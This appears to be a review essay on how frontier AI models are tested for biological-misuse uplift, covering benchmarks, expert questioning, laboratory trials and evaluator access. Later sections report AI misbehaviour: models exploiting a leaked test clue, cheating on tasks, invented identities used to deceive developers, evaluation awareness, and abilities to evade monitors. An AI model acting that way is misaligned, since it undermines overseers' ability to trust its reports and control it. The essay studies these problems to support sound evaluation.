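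The scores are on different scales. Rank correlation measures how well the model orders the variants, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. R² is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. In the bacterial-virus test, the model assigns a probability to every possible mutation, and its score gets worse the less probability it gave to the mutations that appeared. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 12.58 and the threshold of 9.40 means that a model at the threshold would typically give those mutations about 24 times the probability that GPT-6 Astra gave them.

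GPT-6 Astra came closest to a threshold in the virus-shell test, but it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on the same test. The clearest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was in the human-protein test, where Sol had scored 0.30. Mowshowitz read the GPT-6.2 results in November and saw only small net progress on the Critical-level tests. He doubted, without much confidence, that the new models belonged at that level.

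The thresholds are harder to defend than the scores. OpenAI needed to know how accurate a model's predictions must be to give real help to someone designing a new threat. No experiment has established that, and running one would be dangerous. OpenAI therefore set the thresholds for the three newer tests by combining a survey of 14 outside experts with rounds of internal discussion. For the bacterial-virus test, it also considered how well someone could predict mutations just from the patterns in other experimental lines.

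This is a reasonable way to start, but it produces an informed opinion about a relationship that nobody has measured. OpenAI published the thresholds without showing how far the experts disagreed, so it is hard to know whether another 14 experts would have chosen similar numbers. OpenAI set the threshold for the virus-shell test after taking internal and external advice, and calls it preliminary. If it had chosen 0.5 instead of 0.6, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have passed. The other results are less sensitive to a change of that size.

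### How a stand-in can mislead

OpenAI argues that low scores are evidence against dangerous capability because the tests are easier than the dangerous work. The human-protein test, for example, covers only single changes to one protein, and the model receives the results for about half of them before predicting the rest. A model that does badly at this will probably do worse at designing something new.

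The argument works only if the dangerous work depends on the ability that the test measures. A research team that can try many variants in the laboratory doesn't need very accurate predictions. A good score can also mislead. In the virus-shell test, the model receives 5,000 labelled examples and can analyse them with code, so a good score may reflect skill in statistics more than understanding of viruses.

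The four tests also do not match the definition of Critical, because no expert works with the model in any of them and none covers the whole engineering process. OpenAI has begun to look at how much of such a process a model can complete alone. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Turner quotes, describes a simulation by Sequitur Research in which the model had to run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further instructions. The model designed the experiments, operated simulated instruments and had to recover from mistakes. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for that test.

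Checking a model's own designs in a laboratory would remove some of the guesswork, but it is slow. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, ran such checks with safe proteins and concluded that the work requires significant time, technical skill and resources. An evaluator with two or three weeks before a release will usually have to rely on existing experiments.

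Two tests that OpenAI retired in September 2026 show other ways a test can go wrong. One was the protein-binding test on which GPT-6 Astra scored zero. Each problem presented five very similar candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to the target. The model was supposed to work out how many would bind. But the test software contained a variable with "single_true" in its name, and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that there was only one right answer.

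Assuming that the test gave credit only for the exact set of binders, someone guessing blindly among all the possible sets would be right about 3% of the time. Knowing from the clue that the set contained one protein would raise this to 20%, two-thirds of OpenAI's old threshold of 30%, without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts of the models' work, since the scores alone would not have revealed it.

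The released model evidently gained nothing from the clue, since even guessing at random with its help would have scored above zero. The zero also does not show that the model knew nothing about protein binding. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that models from the same family had designed proteins that showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Designing a binder is a different task from picking one out of five near-identical candidates, but these results, which came within three months, show that it would have been wrong to treat the zero as proof of a general weakness.

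In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, and older AI models predicted how well the designs would work. GPT-6 Astra beat a freely available design tool only 11.27% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. A high score might have meant only that a model had learned to reproduce the older models' mistakes, so OpenAI now prefers tests that compare predictions with laboratory measurements.

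### What experts find by questioning a model

A fixed test can only cover what its writers thought to ask, so SecureBio's scientists also question each model directly and follow up on its answers. For GPT-5.5, three PhDs with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning it. OpenAI had turned off its external filters but left the model's trained refusals in place.

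The model's reasoning impressed the scientists. In one case, they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. In another case, it misread a published paper and kept defending its wrong conclusion until the expert pointed out the error.

SecureBio judged that the model might help experienced people more than novices. The model usually discussed concepts and research directions but withheld practical details. An experienced scientist could supply many of those details, but a novice would be stuck without them. The misread paper suggests another reason, since a novice would probably not have noticed the mistake.

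But this judgment applies to a model that refused to give practical help. It doesn't show that novices would gain less from a model without refusals, and SecureBio had no novices try it. When its scientists questioned a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol two months later, they reported "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that could be used for good or harm, though a person still had to supply some of the judgment and perspective the model lacked. This supports the claim about experts but leaves open whether novices would gain less.

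An older controlled study, from OpenAI in early 2024, gives weak evidence in the same direction. In it, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports average accuracy gains with GPT-4 of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the study is inconclusive. The model also blocked about 10% of the students' conversations, which may have lowered their scores.

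### RAND's dialogues with earlier models

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published on 31 December, reached a much more alarming conclusion about models from 2024. It describes long dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brent and McKelvey judged that these models had given accurate guidance for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA, and that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

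Much of their paper argues against the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put all of it into words. In their view, safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security.

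The Norwegian case shows that amateurs do not always fail. It is less useful for estimating how often they succeed, because people rarely hear about those who gave up, and explosives chemistry differs from virology. The dialogues have a similar limitation. Brent and McKelvey knew what a complete answer should contain, so they could tell when the models were right and where to press further, and nobody then tested what a beginner could do with the transcripts in a laboratory. The dialogues are therefore good evidence that someone who knew how to ask could get the information from 2024 models, but much weaker evidence that a novice could have asked for it or used it.

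They still matter as history. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so whatever help it gives remains available. And if Brent and McKelvey were right about these models, the developers' warnings about later ones came too late.

### Why expert judgments are hard to compare

SecureBio and RAND disagree partly because they studied different models and partly because they asked different questions. SecureBio's scientists considered how much a safeguarded model would help people with different levels of skill, while Brent and McKelvey, in the RAND study, considered whether a model's instructions were accurate. A model could easily give accurate instructions that are of little use to a beginner.

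Comparisons are difficult even within one organisation. SecureBio's scientists had difficulty comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 because the two models had different safeguards. The experts' specialities also affect the result. Two of the three who tested GPT-5.5 met so many refusals in their own areas of virology that they had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge. And because a good interviewer's next question depends on the last answer, no two conversations include exactly the same questions.

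OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to question a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who was looking for dangerous ideas, and found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring about the situation they tested, but it is weaker evidence about what the model could do for an expert who gave it detailed direction, which is the situation that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. OpenAI sensibly kept the details private because publishing them could be dangerous, but outsiders therefore have to take the verdict on trust.

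Automatic marking might make judgments of free-form answers more consistent. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automatic marker at RAND but concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. They had trouble writing rubrics that properly handled features such as the order of steps in an answer. A cheaper improvement would be to have the same experts put the same opening questions to helpful-only versions of an old and a new model, without knowing which was which. The experts could still ask their own follow-up questions, and a preference for the new model would be stronger evidence than it is now.

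## Trials that measure whether people do better with AI

Only trials with people directly measure uplift, meaning how much better participants do with AI than with the internet alone. The best trials assign participants to these two groups at random, so that a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. They also keep graders from knowing which participants had access to it.

The 2024 trials tested planning. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet, and OpenAI found no significant gain from GPT-4 either. Models have improved greatly since then, and trials with 2025 models have found much larger effects on written work.

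### Gains on paper

Around the middle of 2025, researchers mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and "in silico" means on a computer.)

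Ten participants had backgrounds such as English, philosophy or political science. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. Most of them did one long coding task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those using AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers.

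Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so those with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. They also report a ratio of odds of 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Zhang and colleagues misdescribe this ratio as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the error.

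The gain varied a good deal between tests.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA-design task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two of these tests, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts still scored higher on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

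Long-Form Virology is the only one of the eight tests on which AI didn't help, possibly because everyone who took it received the scientific paper that contained most of what they needed. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. Uplift depends on what the group without AI has, and AI may add little when that group has good written sources.

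The gains are large partly because a novice can get full credit on a written test by handing in the model's answer without understanding it. Novices might have scored higher if they had done this more often, because on most of the tests the best model working alone beat novices using AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using AI scored 27.7%, while SecureBio had measured 43.8% for o3 alone.

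Participants had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. Most of the AI users tried to check what the models told them, yet the answers they said they were completely certain about earned only about 45% of the marks. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a single one can waste a week of work.

The study was small, especially the part with ten people, and participants knew whether they had AI. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they hardly explain a rise from 5% to 28% on difficult virology questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Those were the safeguards of mid-2025, which developers have since strengthened.

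The UK AI Security Institute found an effect about as large for written protocols, with the AI group having 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible one. This means almost five times as likely only if success is rare. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the AI group had, or 3.4 times the share. If 40% of the internet group had, the AI group's figure would be 76%, less than twice the share.

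The institute has checked its scoring of protocols more thoroughly than most evaluators have. It scores AI-written protocols out of ten for feasibility, where a score below five means something essential is missing, and it has tested some of them in a laboratory to validate the scores. However, its comparison of the two groups of novices ended with a written document, not laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

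Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether such gains carry over to practical work by running a trial with novices in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions, equivalent to about four weeks of full-time work.

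The five tasks were harmless, but together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core of the workflow, and the trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three.

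Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a procedure and choose the right materials from an inventory that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. Firewalls blocked the internet group from using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen their answers, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those classifiers, not how much their public versions would. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

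Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%).

AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of AI users succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates at least that large about 6% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and did meet the standard. But Hong and colleagues ran this comparison on four tasks and did not correct for the greater likelihood of a chance finding when several tasks are tested.

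Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps and recorded how many people completed each one. AI users were ahead at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because a group that starts a task in larger numbers will tend to stay ahead at every later step. A lead this consistent is therefore more likely to arise by chance than if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case the probability would be about one in 180,000. An analysis that treated each task as a whole found a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

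Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce success, although they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend without statistical significance, which seems a fair reading.

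### What the trial could have detected

The trial was too small to settle whether AI made a moderate difference. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. Power depends heavily on how many people succeed.

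If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had about a 29% chance of detecting it. On average, about 10 of the 77 AI users would have finished, compared with 5 of the 76 people in the internet group. But with 5 finishers in the internet group, the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used would have detected a difference only if at least 13 AI users finished, and a doubling would have produced that many only about one time in five. The overall chance of detection is higher because the internet group could have had fewer than 5 finishers by chance, which would have lowered the number needed in the AI group.

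Hong and colleagues report about a 36% chance of detecting a slightly smaller effect, a doubling of the odds. The discrepancy probably comes from the choice of test. The test they first planned to use would have had about a 39% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate, but they replaced it because it is unreliable when so few people succeed. On any of these figures, the trial would probably have missed a doubling. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

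The result is still some evidence against a doubling. Given that nine people finished, a split of four to five is between two and three times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the completion rate. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now lean slightly towards no difference, though AI users' lead at most of the steps is a reason to move back towards a doubling.

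The trial gives much stronger evidence against a very large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. If the true rate for AI users had been 27%, about 21 of them should have finished, and it is very unlikely that only four would have done so by chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for their true completion rate is about 2% to 13%. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete this workflow in the time available.

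Virologists made the least accurate predictions, 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The virologists seem to have overestimated how easily novices could do work that virologists do every day. This is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about what novices can do, although there were only 17 virologists and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

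An attacker could face easier or harder conditions than the trial's participants did. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some of the work and split it into tasks that did not have to fit together. A person starting from nothing would face many more obstacles. But the participants could work only 20 hours a week, couldn't study the tasks at home and couldn't ask anyone for advice. A determined group could spend a year on the work and recruit someone with experience.

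### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Novices with AI were far ahead on most tests in the written study but had at best a modest lead in the laboratory. The two studies used many of the same models, so a difference in the models' ability can't be the main reason the results differ.

The results depend partly on how well people do without AI. Novices with only the internet scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Online videos may have taken the mentor's place by letting novices watch someone do the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

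Another part is how novices used the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. A picture of a failed experiment often shows details that a beginner wouldn't think to mention. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI before the trial, which may not have been enough. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

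The UK AI Security Institute reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. But the institute has published no figures from these studies and no comparison with people who lacked AI. Keen participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully, so their success could reflect their effort rather than the model's help. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but the estimate was imprecise, so the two findings may not conflict.

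The models also gave a lot of bad advice, most clearly in the DNA-joining task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them, which required no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Taken alone, that count would suggest that poor laboratory technique was the reason only 12 of them completed the task.

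In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found instead that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 participants used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also chose a method that could work. The remaining 31 participants would have failed regardless of their lab skills.

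This changes the estimate of how hard the manual part was. Twelve of 56 people succeeded (21%), but among the 29 who made the right choices, the success rate was 41%. That higher figure may be too optimistic for novices in general, since people who made the right choices were probably better at the rest of the task too. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so good advice would not have been enough for everyone. But a good part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was the models failing at work they could in principle do entirely on a computer. Completing this task was the only one of the 22 steps on which the internet group was ahead.

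Better models can fix wrong advice. If poor manual technique had caused most of the failures instead, better models might change little, at least until they could watch people work and correct them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely, although nobody can tell from transcripts how many more people would have finished with these models.

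People with some training may already gain more from AI than complete beginners, as SecureBio's scientists suspected and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests. The Active Site trial found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how AI affected participants' success at growing cells, but it is a poor test of this idea because all its participants were novices, with a narrow range of experience.

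Even professionals seem to get more help from AI with desk work than with laboratory work. In September 2026, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it isn't helping as much in the laboratory, so inexperience can't be the whole reason for the gap.

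### Trials with newer models

Evidence from 2026 models is mostly about written work. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans for virology work with AI than with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The improvement is a much stronger result than OpenAI's inconclusive 2024 result for experts, but again nobody had to carry out the plans.

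No laboratory trial of novices as large as Active Site's seems to have been published for 2026 models. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the first results, then asked what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% if the trial took place in 2030. These forecasts are low, given that the forecasters had just seen how quickly models were improving. They had probably learned from their earlier overestimate, but they did not know that wrong advice had caused so many of the failures in one task. A higher forecast for 2026 would have been reasonable with that information.

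If the forecasters were right, a repeat of the same size would be almost useless for comparing the two groups, because it could not distinguish 7% from 6.6%. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, to nearly 22%. Researchers could make a new trial more sensitive by recruiting more people or giving them more time. They could also decide in advance to count the steps each person completes, because many participants get only part of the way. But completing the early steps would be weaker evidence of danger than finishing.

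### Why a trial cannot decide a release

A laboratory trial takes much longer than a developer usually waits before releasing a model. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), says the gap between the end of a model's training and its planned release is usually days or a few weeks. The trial's sessions alone lasted eight weeks, and the results appeared nearly six months after that. The co-author also says the preparation took a team of four more than a year, including time to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. A repeat should be quicker to set up, but the laboratory sessions would still take eight weeks.

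Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so most of the results reflect models from the first half of 2025. By the time Hong and colleagues published, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper's evidence was about models that their developers had already replaced.

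Shorter trials can fit into a release schedule. Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped novices write plans for acquiring biological weapons, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the gain contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. But the shorter trials were smaller and less realistic. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift trials often had only eight to ten participants, so one unusually able person could change the result, and written plans do not test laboratory work.

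METR's article makes much the same proposal as Ho and Berg, a laboratory trial about every six months with benchmarks in between. The trials would show how benchmark scores relate to what people can do, so evaluators could interpret a new score with more confidence. This is sensible, but it would take several trials to work. A single trial shows what one generation of models did for novices, and the relationship between scores and uplift could easily change once models stop giving bad advice. Testing an old and a new model side by side would be more informative. Adding another model costs little once the participants are there, as METR's article points out, but splitting the same number of people into more groups would reduce the statistical power of a trial that already had too little.

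A trial can cost less than a set of test questions. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two sets of biology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Finding people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money, according to METR's article. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and research that nobody has done before has no simple measure of success.

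The proposal also assumes that a developer can act on a result that arrives after release. The company behind a closed model can tighten its filters or restrict access if a trial finds more uplift than expected. METR's article recommends that companies build and test their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop. The public would still have access to the model in the meantime, which may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the delay is short.

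The delay is a much bigger problem for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A trial of a closed model with similar abilities could serve as a substitute, since closed models usually reach a given level first. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that closed models were four to eight months ahead. The Active Site trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication. Even if a trial of that length began on the day a closed model came out, open-weight models of similar ability might well be available before the results were published.

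## What outside evaluators are given, and what the public is told

Laboratory trials take longer than most release schedules allow, so evaluators who want to report before a release have to work with the model versions the developer provides, for as long as the developer lets them. These terms vary a lot between tests and limit what an evaluator can conclude.

### Versions and testing time

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the external biological filters off but the trained refusals in place. The refusals had little effect on the knowledge tests, where the model refused at most about 5% of the questions, but they affected the agentic tests much more. The model frequently refused on the protein-design tasks, and it wholly or partly refused 23% of its attempts at the DNA-screening task.

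Switching off GPT-5.5's filters also made a comparison of safeguards unreliable. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the hazardous prompts than GPT-5.4 on BioTIER, SecureBio's 542-prompt test of refusals, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on. The results therefore couldn't show which model would refuse more in public use. Because GPT-5.5 was tested with only some of its safeguards on, it was poorly suited to measuring either ability or protection.

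Two months later, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The version intended for launch refused the DNA-screening task outright, while the helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had seen. Under the April terms, SecureBio might have recorded refusals and learned little about what the model could do.

However, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with BioTIER only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A limited first release still leaves time to act on such a result before the general public gets the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio safeguarded versions as well, and included the BioTIER result, 82.9%, in the safety report it published with the model.

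Other evaluators of GPT-6 Astra had less time. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had three days, including two with fast access to a version that showed its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Apollo had never had access to this reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare the new model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that it may be in a test) with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but the testing was short and the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of either good or bad alignment.

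The UK's AISI studied how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra from its reasoning and actions. It completed four non-agentic tests but could not complete the agentic ones. It therefore found that the model had abilities that could help it evade a monitor, but not how much they would help in practice. Because of problems with the interface, summaries of the model's reasoning, which AISI intended to use for monitoring in its cybersecurity tests, were also missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated tasks.

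To its credit, OpenAI stated these limitations in its safety report. But someone who sees only the names AISI and Apollo in a list of outside evaluators will probably assume a more thorough examination than either had time for.

UK AISI summarises advice from its French counterpart, INESIA, that evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first work out which results matter to the decision. This advice would have favoured the agentic tests of GPT-6 Astra, although four finished tests may be more useful than one unfinished test that is more relevant.

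Some questions would remain even if evaluators had more time with a checkpoint. METR (2026) had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worried that future models might appear to behave better only because they had learned to evade OpenAI's internal monitoring. It considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

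### Scope, money and the right to publish

Developers' own staff carry out the main risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI companies, describes outside assessments as a complement that can confirm results, add independence or supply expertise. Its members use them "where appropriate". Some governments impose legal duties, but otherwise the developer decides whether to invite an evaluator, which versions to share and when access ends.

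Within those limits, evaluators often choose their own methods. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio kept control of how it tested the model. AISI wrote a new test for GPT-6 Astra because models had recently attacked real software projects.

OpenAI had more influence over the work of four private companies that tried to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI reported that none of them found a jailbreak that met its criteria, which concern how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it weakens the model's abilities. Both are sensible things to measure, but OpenAI set the thresholds and did not report how many attacks failed to meet them.

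Payment creates another possible conflict of interest. SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some tests and accepts no money for others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the results. These rules prevent the most obvious kind of influence, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason not to annoy the company, even if it works for free.

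Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. No company would then pay its own evaluator directly. But the companies could still withhold access, and the fund would need firm rules to keep them from influencing who receives grants.

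The right to publish matters at least as much as the money. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its article. The two organisations informally agreed that this review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

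This right could easily have mattered. METR tried to measure the length of the software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model cheated often. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been confidential and had pointed to a worse conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it. Nothing suggests OpenAI would have done so, but readers had only an informal understanding to rely on.

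SecureBio has stronger terms, under which developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its results out of context.

OpenAI published AISI's and Apollo's findings on GPT-6 Astra in its own safety report. The report included unfavorable findings, such as that the model had invented identities to deceive software developers in AISI's simulations. But readers cannot check from a developer's summary what else an evaluator found.

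None of these evaluators can make a developer act. After AISI warned about monitoring, OpenAI wrote that its alignment tests still made it confident enough to release GPT-6 Astra. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but did not say what the limit was.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has written a standard called AEF-1 to make good terms more common. SecureBio helped to write it and has described how it applies the main requirements:

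| Subject | SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| Access | Ask for a version close to the one users will get and for versions without filters or trained refusals; disclose which versions were available and say publicly if access was inadequate |
| Independence | Disclose funding and other conflicts of interest; keep control of methods, analysis and writing |
| Disclosure | Publish the results, along with the tests, tools, settings and dates of access |
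| Sensitive material | Withhold hazardous or proprietary details; say whether this materially affects the conclusions |

All of these obligations fall on the evaluator. SecureBio can ask for a helpful-only version, but AEF-1 doesn't require the developer to provide one. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can test the version it was given and report the problem, or decline the work. The standard therefore depends on companies wanting to avoid a public statement that they gave too little access. That may influence a company that wants to look responsible, but another could hire an evaluator that hasn't adopted the standard, or test its models only in-house.

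Following AEF-1 doesn't guarantee that a test is good, either, so SecureBio has added its own rules. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest, since a large gap could mean the other questions have leaked. It forbids companies to train on its tests. It gives them only summary scores, which prevents them from tuning a model to particular tasks but makes it harder for them to see exactly what went wrong.

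### Reporting results to the public

Most people who read about a model's biology tests rely on the developer's published safety report, often called a model report or system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for these reports, based on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, but not uplift trials or open-ended questioning by experts. It is used to grade the quality of the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test can get full marks.

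STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a test marked by people requires different information from one marked by software. The criteria cover the danger the test relates to, how the evaluator built and marked it, how the evaluator elicited the model's performance, and how well the model and human experts did. They also cover the developer's conclusions, including how long it had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed.

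Three of STREAM's creators then applied the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Two of them graded most of the tests separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. The companies wrote the reports before the standard existed, so the audit measured how they already reported such tests.

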